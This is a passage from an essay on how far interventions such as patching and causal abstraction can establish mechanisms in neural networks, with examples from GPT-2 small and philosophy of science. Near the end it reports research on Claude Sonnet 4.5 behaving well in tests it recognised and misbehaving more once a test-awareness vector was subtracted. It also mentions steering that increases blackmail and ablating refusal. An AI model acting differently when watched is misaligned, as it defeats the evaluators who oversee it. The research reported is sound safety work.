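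| The 26 heads perform the task | Mean ablation of all other heads | Intervention | They keep 87% of the average logit difference while every MLP still runs |
| The network runs the three-step algorithm | Whole-circuit tests; sentences that repeat both names | Intervention; observation | Repetition strongly affects which name the model picks |

The claim about the S-inhibition heads has the most direct support. Wang and colleagues changed the heads' signal and saw both the name movers' attention and the output change. The claim about name moving is supported by a reading of the weights and by observations, which agree, but it may be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of it is a general procedure for copying from a list of options. If so, "name mover" describes what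 the heads do on these sentences, which leaves open the wider question of what a component's role is.

The name "duplicate token head" goes further beyond its evidence. On random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most strongly to earlier copies of the current token, as a detector of repetition would. But Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to see whether the heads match identical tokens and copy their positions. They say they lacked time for this and for a fuller analysis of the induction heads' weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since done part of the induction-head analysis, by editing two components of head 5.5's weights and finding that its induction pattern disappeared. Wang and colleagues also left open what exactly the position signal is. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes that it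 depends only on the name's relative position, while Makelov and colleagues looked for it in single directions of the model's activations.

The 26 heads need the MLPs to perform the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they measured the circuit. In a separate experiment, they knocked out every MLP after the first, and the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model could no longer do the task. They say they do not understand what the MLPs contribute.

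The largest step is from the circuit to the algorithm. Wang and colleagues introduce the algorithm as one that "suffices to perform this task", which makes it a how-possibly explanation, and then claim that the circuit implements it. The circuit matches the algorithm only loosely. Step 1 is to identify all the names, but no group of heads does that. The duplicate token heads, which correspond to this step, look for repeated tokens of any kind. Step 2 removes a name, whereas the patching results suggest that the S-inhibition heads mostly steer attention away from a position. On ordinary task sentences, avoiding the name and avoiding its position have the same effect. Wang and colleagues found the difference only because they built sentences in which the effects differ.

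The algorithm also can't explain the model's mistakes, because it never makes any on these sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit does better. With mean ablation, it gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. They then searched for omitted pairs of a head and a token position that would bring the errors back, and added 63 of them to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model gets wrong, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the rest by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit accounts for much of how GPT-2 small gets the answer right but omits much of what leads the model to the wrong name.

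## The view that interventions can establish a mechanism

Many interpretability researchers and some philosophers of science think that enough of the right interventions can justify, not merely suggest, a causal claim about how a network works. Their argument starts from an account of explanation in which interventions are central.

### Explaining as saying what would have been different

Hempel thought that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected. Woodward (1997) argues that a good explanation should also let people answer "what if things had been different" questions about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. One of his examples explains the strength of an electric field in a way that lets people work out how the field would change if the initial conditions changed. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the central claim of his later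 book on the theory, *Making Things Happen*, is that causation and explanation essentially involve the possibility of intervention.

An intervention, in this technical sense, changes one thing in a way that can affect the outcome only through that thing. For example, pushing down the needle of a barometer is an intervention on the reading. Doing so doesn't cause a storm, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

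On this view, even one ablation explains a little, because it answers a what-if question. Suppose again that zeroing head H lowers the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" from 4.0 to 1.5. We then know what the difference would be if H's output were zero. Someone who understood the model could answer many more of these questions, including what would happen if H's output came from a prompt about Big Ben, or if a later MLP were replaced as well. How far an ablation result falls short of an explanation then depends largely on how many such questions one compact account can answer correctly.

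Woodward's theory is about causes, but philosophers also want to know which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. Craver proposed a test for this in 2007, called mutual manipulability. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes it, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part.

Researchers can run both halves of the test on a network. In the first, they change the part by ablation or patching and record the model's behaviour. In the second, they change the behaviour by giving the model a different prompt and record what the part does. Wang and colleagues' patching and attention results suggest that the name mover heads in GPT-2 small pass both halves. A head that responded to the repeated name but had no effect when patched would pass only the second.

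Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that this kind of mutual manipulation is impossible, because an ideal intervention has to change one variable independently of the other, and nobody can do that with a whole and its part. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver et al., 2021) replied with an amended test, based on the idea that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and output. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the amended account reduces membership of a mechanism to causal mediation. That may disappoint philosophers who wanted a separate relation between parts and wholes, but it suits interpretability well, because activation patching and path patching measure what mediates between a prompt and an output.

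### An easier thing to study than a brain

Biologists rarely get close to an ideal intervention. A lesion damages neighbouring tissue, no two animals are identical, and an unmeasured factor may affect both the part and the behaviour. This last problem, called confounding, is especially serious in epidemiology. If people who take vitamins live longer, the vitamins may be the cause, or richer people may buy more vitamins and live longer for other reasons.

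A neural network has no hidden variables of the ordinary kind, because researchers have its full computation graph and know everything that feeds into each component. If they overwrite one activation and run the same prompt again, any change in the output must come from the overwriting. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the study of weather, brains and economies, and conclude that researchers can hold claims about a network's structure to the highest standard of experimental falsification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researchers' position to that of a biologist who knows the exact reactions in every cell of the body.

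In a sense, researchers already have a complete explanation of every output, because they can write down each multiplication and addition the network performed on the prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it is far too long to help anyone understand the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this situation as something of a paradox. Researchers still need to find a short description in terms people understand and show that it is true of the full computation.

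### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed model of the same process. In interpretability, the simple model is the proposed algorithm and the detailed one is the network. If the algorithm is a correct simplification, intervening on it and making the corresponding intervention on the network should produce matching results.

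A researcher who wants to use it goes through four steps:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a high-level model, with a few named variables and rules for computing each one from the others.
2. Choose an alignment, which assigns a group of the network's activations to each variable and says which activation values stand for which values of the variable. Activations assigned to no variable are left out of the description.
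3. Carry out interchange interventions. Run both models on a base input, but set one variable, and the activations aligned with it, to the values they have on a second input called the source.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

In the network, step 3 is ordinary activation patching. The theory adds a prediction, derived from the algorithm, for each patch.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers without error. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. The researcher suspects that a hidden unit, L3, holds S1.

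Take [1, 3, 5] as the base and [4, 5, 6] as the source. On the base, S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On the source, S1 is 9. Replacing 4 with 9 in the algorithm changes its output on the base to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies the activation of L3 from the source run into the base run of the network. Other ideas about L3 lead to other predictions:

| What L3 holds | Network's output after the swap |
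|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The first number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The second number only | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| The total of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

Ablating L3 would probably have produced a wrong answer in every row but the last, which would have shown only that L3 matters. The swap distinguishes all five rows. The algorithm also predicts when a swap should change nothing. For example, the source [2, 2, 6] has the same S1 as the base, so copying L3 from that run should leave the output at 9.

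Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the algorithm predicts the network's output correctly:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

Interchange intervention accuracy can differ from ordinary accuracy. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9 and the network adds them perfectly, but L3 really holds only the first number. After a swap, the network outputs the sum of the source's first number and the base's second and third, whereas the algorithm would output the sum of the source's first and second and the base's third. These agree only when both inputs have the same second number, which happens one time in ten. The hypothesis therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 10%, even though the network's accuracy at addition is 100%. Stanford AI Lab reports that trained models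 can likewise have perfect accuracy on a task and imperfect interchange intervention accuracy. The two measures are guaranteed to match only if every input serves as its own source, because then the swap changes nothing.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which they could check every case. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the base input is triangle–triangle, triangle–square and the source input is square–triangle, triangle–triangle, the answer to both is "false", because only one pair in each matches. Replacing the base's result for the first pair with the source's gives two mismatches, so the output should change to "true". A network that had only carried over the source's answer would still output "false".

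Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons aligned to each pair. Three shapes in four places make 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine it with two sources, one for each pair. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for every combination. This is about as good as evidence from interventions can get, though it helped that the researchers already knew which algorithm the network followed.

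When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. The information about each pair was spread across overlapping sets of neurons, so they could not test the hypothesis by swapping any group of neurons. An earlier study had solved this problem with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations so that each variable gets its own set of directions. In the rotated coordinates, the algorithm was an exact abstraction of the trained network. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defends this kind of search against the charge that it can create the effects it finds.

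The match is less exact in language models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, on a simple reasoning task. Wu and colleagues report an interchange intervention accuracy of around 85%, even on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment. This is a strong result for a hypothesis that could have failed on every swap, but the algorithm still predicted the wrong output for roughly one swap in seven. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes the goal for large models as approximate causal abstraction.

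A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the algorithm may be right and the alignment wrong. Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible alignments astronomically large and recommends using other methods to narrow them down before testing. High scores are also hard to interpret, since later proofs show that researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on the alignment map.

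The conclusions a patching experiment can support also depend on how detailed the high-level model is. Stanford AI Lab notes that the standard way of tracing effects through a component corresponds to a model with three variables in a chain: input, component and output. A successful patch of head H confirms that chain. It can't confirm that H looks up a city, because the chain doesn't specify what H computes. To test that, the researcher has to write a model with a variable for the city and derive different predictions for different cities.

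### Writing the hypothesis down first

Causal scrubbing takes the demand for explicit predictions further. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues that researchers had been judging interpretations by ad hoc methods, so evaluating a result required a deep understanding of both the model and the interpretation. It proposes that researchers state the hypothesis formally and then derive the test from it mechanically.

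A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed interpretation, and a map from the interpretation's graph to the network's. The hypothesis implies that anything in the network that the map leaves out is unimportant to the behaviour. The algorithm then replaces as many activations as the hypothesis permits. It swaps an unimportant activation for its value on any random input, and an important one for its value on a random input that the interpretation treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

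In Redwood's example, the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so replacing A's activation on one with its activation on the other should not hurt performance. If A tracks the exact size of the number and the network uses that information, the swap will hurt performance. The method applies such swaps throughout the network at once, working back from the output. One test combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

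The test exposed flaws in Redwood's own hypotheses. The first was about a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers scored performance on a scale where the intact model gets 100% and shuffling the labels gives 0%. They claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output, then added claims about how those heads obtain it. The scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance with one set of added claims, 84% with another, and 72% with both. They concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways.

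They also tested the usual explanation of induction heads, which is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, on text where induction was likely to help, a simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of performance. They then revised it to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens rather than one, to include some additional routes for information, and to treat three heads in the first layer separately. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

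The 35% is more informative than the 86%. Researchers had good reasons to believe the simple hypothesis, and a test derived from it showed that it left out most of what the model was doing. The 86% is weaker evidence because the researchers revised the hypothesis after seeing how it scored.

In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, said the method's main contribution was its negative results. He said it had also given mediocre results on the circuit for "Mary and John", and that the team gave up interpretability research a few months later. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, but he still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. His comments leave the case for intervention largely intact, since its supporters want a test that can reject popular explanations, but they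 count much more heavily against the explanations themselves.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

All these tests presuppose that a network does its task in some definite way that a researcher could get right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this directly. They hold that a network which performs well on new data has learned structure from its training data, and that an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of that structure, the "ur-explanation", exists whether or not anyone has found it. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful, and not just behaviourally faithful, only if it matches the ur-explanation step by step.

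A network that adds three numbers illustrates the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. The descriptions "it adds the first two, then the third" and "it adds the last two, then the first" both have perfect behavioural faithfulness, because both always give the right total. But they differ on the intermediate sum, so if the network computes only one such sum, at most one description can be explanatorily faithful. Swaps can distinguish the two descriptions, which is impossible by comparing outputs on ordinary inputs alone.

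Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this argument to show that researchers can recognise a faithful explanation when they have one. They apply it first to the network, whose success on new data would be miraculous if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher says they do, it could be wrong only by a great coincidence.

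They use "represent" in a testable sense, with three criteria taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property of the input. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. For instance, patching in activations from an input that has the property could make the model treat an input without it as if the property were present. Researchers can check only the first criterion without intervening.

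The argument from coincidence is persuasive when an explanation makes many precise predictions that could have failed, but less so when it makes a few loose ones, because many false explanations would pass too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They suggest that passing statistical tests like those of Shi and colleagues would be a reason to believe that a circuit is explanatorily faithful, but add in a footnote that the tests people run in practice may be much too weak. GPT-2 small's circuit failed Shi and colleagues' tests, so even by this view's standards its explanation is not yet established. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks have merely memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case the true explanation may not be interesting.

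### Why one result is not enough

Supporters of this view acknowledge limits on what a single experiment can show. Stanford AI Lab calls an output of 14 in the addition example "a piece of evidence" that L3 holds S1, and says that the researcher has shown this only if the network and the algorithm agree in this way on all inputs. Wu and colleagues say that even an algorithm that scores 100% faithfully explains only how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Redwood describes interpretability as defeasible reasoning, in which a later argument can overturn a good earlier one. It admits that a hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing while ignoring components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name mover heads, and that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

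The addition example shows why they want many results. Suppose that L3 holds twice the second number plus the third, while another unit holds the first number minus the second. The output adds the two units, so it is always correct. L3 holds 11 on the base [1, 3, 5] and 16 on the source [4, 5, 6]. Swapping in the source value raises the output from 9 to 14, as the original hypothesis predicted. A trained network could easily learn an odd arrangement like this one, and this swap would not reveal it. A swap from the source [2, 2, 6] would reveal it, because L3 holds 10 there and the output becomes 8, while the original hypothesis predicts 9.

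With three digits, there are only 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so a computer can run them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token prompts. The results that support a proposed mechanism in a language model therefore always come from a small sample of the possible swaps, and the researchers choose how to draw that sample.

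## The view that causal claims need stated assumptions

A patching result depends on which swaps researchers run, which metric and replacement value they choose, and what they assume about the rest of the network. Several recent papers argue that an intervention supports a causal claim only if certain conditions hold, and that researchers rarely state those conditions.

Conclusions that omit a necessary condition are easy to find. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that activation patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims", but they list no conditions for the method. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if patching an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere". That follows only if the activation could have changed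 the output by itself. If two components work only together, restoring just one leaves the output unchanged, even though the output depends on both.

### Saying what an experiment measures

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their claims in the vocabulary of causal inference, the study of how data can support conclusions about cause and effect. They start with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question. "How much does head H matter for recalling where landmarks are?" is too vague to specify an estimand. It could refer to the average fall in the logit difference from setting H's output to zero, or the average recovery from pasting H's clean output into a corrupted run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities, so two papers can report different quantities as H's "effect".

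A claim also needs an intervention class, the set of manipulations it covers, such as zeroing H or swapping in its output from other landmark prompts. The last term is the equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not show which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, zeroing H can't distinguish between the hypotheses that H moves the landmark, moves the city or supplies a fixed background level. These stay in one equivalence class until someone tries another experiment, such as mean ablation.

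Evidence identifies a claim when, together with the assumptions, it rules out the alternatives. Often it only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that are all consistent with the evidence and assumptions. Researchers should then report the whole class rather than the explanation they favour.

### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

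- **Association:** do some activations predict whether the model will refuse?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. A drug trial shows why interventions and counterfactuals differ. Suppose that 70% of treated patients recover, compared with 50% of untreated patients. The trial would give this result if 20% of people recover only with the drug and it harms nobody, but also if 50% recover only with the drug and 30% only without it. For a treated patient who recovered, the chance that the drug made the difference is 20/70, or 29%, in the first case and 50/70, or 71%, in the second. A larger trial would not show which case is true, because nobody can see how a treated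 patient would have done without treatment.

Joshi and colleagues place ablation and patching on the intervention rung, and argue that papers often describe the results in language that belongs on the counterfactual one. They set common claims beside what the evidence supports. Slightly reworded, the entries that bear most on circuits are:

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, for the chosen kind of ablation |
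| This is the circuit for the behaviour | One circuit produces matching output, and others may do so too |
| The behaviour needs this component | Intervening on the component is enough to produce the behaviour, but other routes may exist |
| The mechanism works beyond the tested prompts | The effect holds on those particular prompts |

The inference from the right-hand column to the left can be very short. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a circuit as causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour.

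Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how common such steps are. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, place both the method and the wording of each claim on the ladder. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. This figure is uncertain, because when seven language models repeated the ratings from a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, and the models' agreement about wording fell below the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. They present the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand papers, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

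### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, put the complaint in four words: "Validation is not identification." A validation metric such as faithfulness records what happened when researchers intervened. An identification assumption is a condition under which that result singles out the proposed mechanism. They list three for activation patching:

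1. Circuit completeness: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
2. Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.
3. Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the causal property the claim is about.

A circuit can get a good faithfulness score even when an assumption behind the analysis is false, for example when it leaves out a second circuit running in parallel. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related problem. It compared circuits whose mechanism is known with edited alternatives of the same size, and faithfulness sometimes ranked an alternative higher even though it reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on held-out data.

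Lin and Liu's remedy is a disclosure rule for papers that use causal language. Authors should:

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
- name the strategy that identifies it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
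- discuss what would be left of the conclusions if key assumptions failed.

They audited ten deliberately chosen papers to show that the field needs the rule. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five used a validation metric as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept validation and identification separate. One person did the coding.

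Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two coders, and report that none of these had such a section either. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. The number of papers that substituted a validation metric was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The extension therefore adds little to the first audit, which shows only that some prominent papers don't set out their assumptions in one place.

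Papers can test an assumption without labelling it as one. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 small, but the paper's completeness criterion directly tests circuit completeness, and the circuit failed the hardest version of it. Under the disclosure rule, Wang and colleagues would still have had to explain what that failure meant for their claim that the circuit implements the three-step algorithm.

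### Scores as averages with error bounds

Stating assumptions is of limited use if the measurement is vague. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes an interventional score as an average over two populations, which the researcher has to declare:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from the distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the score of that run, between 0 and 1. Researchers can only run a sample, so the estimate needs an error bound. The simplest is Hoeffding's: with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $n$ independent runs lies within

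$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts the results of 170 swaps out of 200. Its interchange intervention accuracy is 85%, but at 95% confidence the bound is about ±10 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Getting the bound down to one point would take about 18,400 swaps.

This bound holds only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance and ran only one test. A researcher who watches the results and stops when they look good, or who scans 144 heads and reports the best, needs a different calculation. Asiaee gives methods for both situations. In his experiments, one of these methods reached the same conclusions with roughly a tenth to a thirtieth of the runs.

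The choice of interventions can matter much more than sampling error. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then swapped unit values between pairs of images in both the original and compressed networks, and compared the networks' predictions. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed about 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are correct, but either would be hard to interpret without the swap rate. Other choices matter too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits and concludes that the evidence does not hold up when those choices change.

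A narrow error bound also does not pick out one explanation. On the "Mary and John" task, Asiaee tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads. They recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour, and he used his method to certify that each recovers at least 95%. He states that the method solves estimation but leaves identification open. With enough runs, researchers can estimate $\theta$ as precisely as they like without learning whether $\theta$ is the right quantity for their question.

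### Are the counterfactuals really out of reach?

Joshi and colleagues' use of the ladder depends on the claim that patching does not reach the counterfactual rung. But patching differs from a drug trial in this respect, because anyone with the weights can run a network on the same prompt with and without the patch, while a trial cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the unobserved background conditions from what happened, change the variable of interest, and compute the outcome with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model required for the other two. In their example, a model has answered "Paris" to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the question is what it would have answered if its layer-5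 activation had come from a prompt about the Colosseum.

An ordinary forward pass has no unobserved conditions to infer. Asiaee points out that a network has no extra randomness, so the input and the intervention fix every activation and the output. The network itself is the structural model, so a researcher can rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt, overwrite the layer-5 activation and read the answer. If the model samples its output tokens, she can save and reuse the random seed.

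The same is true of their formula for necessity. It says that component $S$ is necessary on prompt $x_0$ if setting its activation to zero changes the output:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

If two heads can substitute for each other, neither counts as necessary, even if both are active. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces this conceptual problem with necessity to the counterfactual theory of causation, which it says interpretability researchers take for granted.

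Joshi and colleagues classify patching inconsistently. The guide they used to rate the 186 claims puts single-prompt patching on the counterfactual rung, but they also say it is an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide. The guide treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while their checklist for authors treats it as an associational one. These inconsistencies make the 53.5% figure even harder to interpret.

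Their point about averages is stronger. Suppose that ablating H lowers the average logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" from 4.0 to 2.0. The difference may have fallen to 2.0 on every prompt, so the model always still preferred "Paris". Or it may have fallen to 0 on half the prompts and stayed at 4.0 on the rest, so the model lost its preference on half of them. The researcher already has the result for each prompt and only needs to report it.

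When a causal claim is about something other than activations, researchers must first specify which activations represent it. For example, to ask what the model would have answered if it had placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they have to say which activations stand for the city. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a candidate algorithm as a deterministic causal model. Researchers can therefore compute exactly what the algorithm would do under an intervention, just as they can for the network, but the map between the algorithm and the network is uncertain.

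The idea of an equivalence class is more useful here than the ladder. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them. Landmark and city also change together when a researcher patches between "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To separate them, the researcher can paste H's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into "The Colosseum is in the country of". If H moves the city, the patch should favour "Paris". If H moves the landmark and a later component looks up the country, the patch should favour "France". Rerunning the original pair could not reveal this difference. Even with well-chosen prompts, several maps can pass the same tests.

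### What the comparison with econometrics adds

Economists often can't run the experiment they would like, so they have to rely on assumptions. To estimate how military service affected men's earnings, for example, economists have used the Vietnam War draft lottery. They compare men with different lottery numbers and assume that a man's number affected his earnings only by changing whether he served. Because this assumption is explicit, critics can challenge it directly by pointing out that some men may have stayed in college to avoid the draft, which could also have affected their earnings.

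Many of the assumptions economists must make hold by construction in a network. Nothing confounds an activation that the researcher has overwritten, and patching a run on one prompt has no effect on a separate run on another. A paper that copied an economist's list would therefore fill its new section with trivial statements. But the lottery assumption does have a counterpart in pathway exclusivity, since both require an intervention to affect the outcome only through the intended route. Lin and Liu say they want to borrow the practice of disclosure, not any particular framework, and they recognise that authors could satisfy the rule with boilerplate.

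Interpretability researchers can also test many assumptions that economists can only defend, and when a test is easy to run, running it is more useful than disclosing the assumption. The rule is most useful for assumptions that no feasible set of experiments can fully check, especially the assumption that certain activations stand for a variable in the proposed explanation. For head H, a researcher might state that the claim "H moves the city" depends on the assumption that H's activation carries the city rather than the landmark, and that a shift towards "France" on the mixed prompts would count against it. Another researcher could then run that experiment without first working out what the claim meant.

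## The view that an explanation need only be useful

Pragmatists about explanation judge a causal story by what it lets people predict and control, and don't require it to describe the one true mechanism. On this view, a researcher who can predict the effect of patching head H on every ordinary landmark prompt may have all the explanation she needs, even if she hasn't found out whether H moves the city or the landmark.

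### Explanations with a purpose

Van Fraassen, who raised the "bad lot" objection, set out a pragmatic account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that whether an answer is good depends on what the person asking wants to know. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" is a good answer in one conversation and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" in another, and nobody has to decide which is the real explanation. He also thought that a theory's power to explain makes it more useful but gives no extra reason to believe it, which puts him at odds with Lipton.

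Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) defends explanations that are partly false. Scientists often assume things they know to be untrue, such as that a surface has no friction or that a population is infinitely large. Potochnik argues that these idealisations help people understand the world by removing detail and leaving a causal pattern that people can grasp. One can read the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences this way. It treats the other 118 heads as constants, which they are not, but still keeps most of the model's average score.

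This view suits neural networks well because any explanation short enough to use has to omit most of the computation, and what to omit depends on what people want to do with the explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can describe the same circuit in terms of how attention routes information or in terms of a simplified form of its weight matrices, and that the choice reflects their priorities.

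Pragmatists can still value truth. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes an argument that people first valued truth because true beliefs are useful for almost any purpose, whereas a false belief may work in one situation and fail in the next. If so, an explanation that keeps working across many situations gives people most of what they wanted from a true one.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

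On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda, who had co-written two of the standard guides to activation patching, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team gave several reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when a prompt is a test. Progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, also meant that "we can't get clean info from causal interventions".

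The team proposed that researchers choose a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a North Star, that would help make artificial general intelligence go well. Researchers would then measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test that they can run on today's models. The team also recommended trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complicated ones only when those fail.

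The main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts and understood little about how the model recognised a test.

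Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that partial understanding can be enough. But the result depends on the causal assumption that subtracting the vector uncovered the misbehaviour rather than caused it. That assumption could be wrong if the vector also carried something related to misbehaviour. The team raises this possibility in a footnote but doubts it happened here.

Under this approach, a causal explanation can still be useful if it makes a prediction that could fail. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour, and gives less weight to finding that a feature labelled "evaluation awareness" is causally active than to finding that a steering vector makes the model blackmail people more often.

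In 2026 the programme became recognised in the field without displacing the older programme. Barez and colleagues list it as one of six research orientations and say that none is best for every purpose. Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it leads to outside the field. They say that successful cases are still a fairly small fraction of the literature, and cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

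### Explanations as surrogate models

"Useful" is a vague standard until someone specifies what the explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a precise version. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it involved many statistical tests without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance. Interpretability methods can likewise return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

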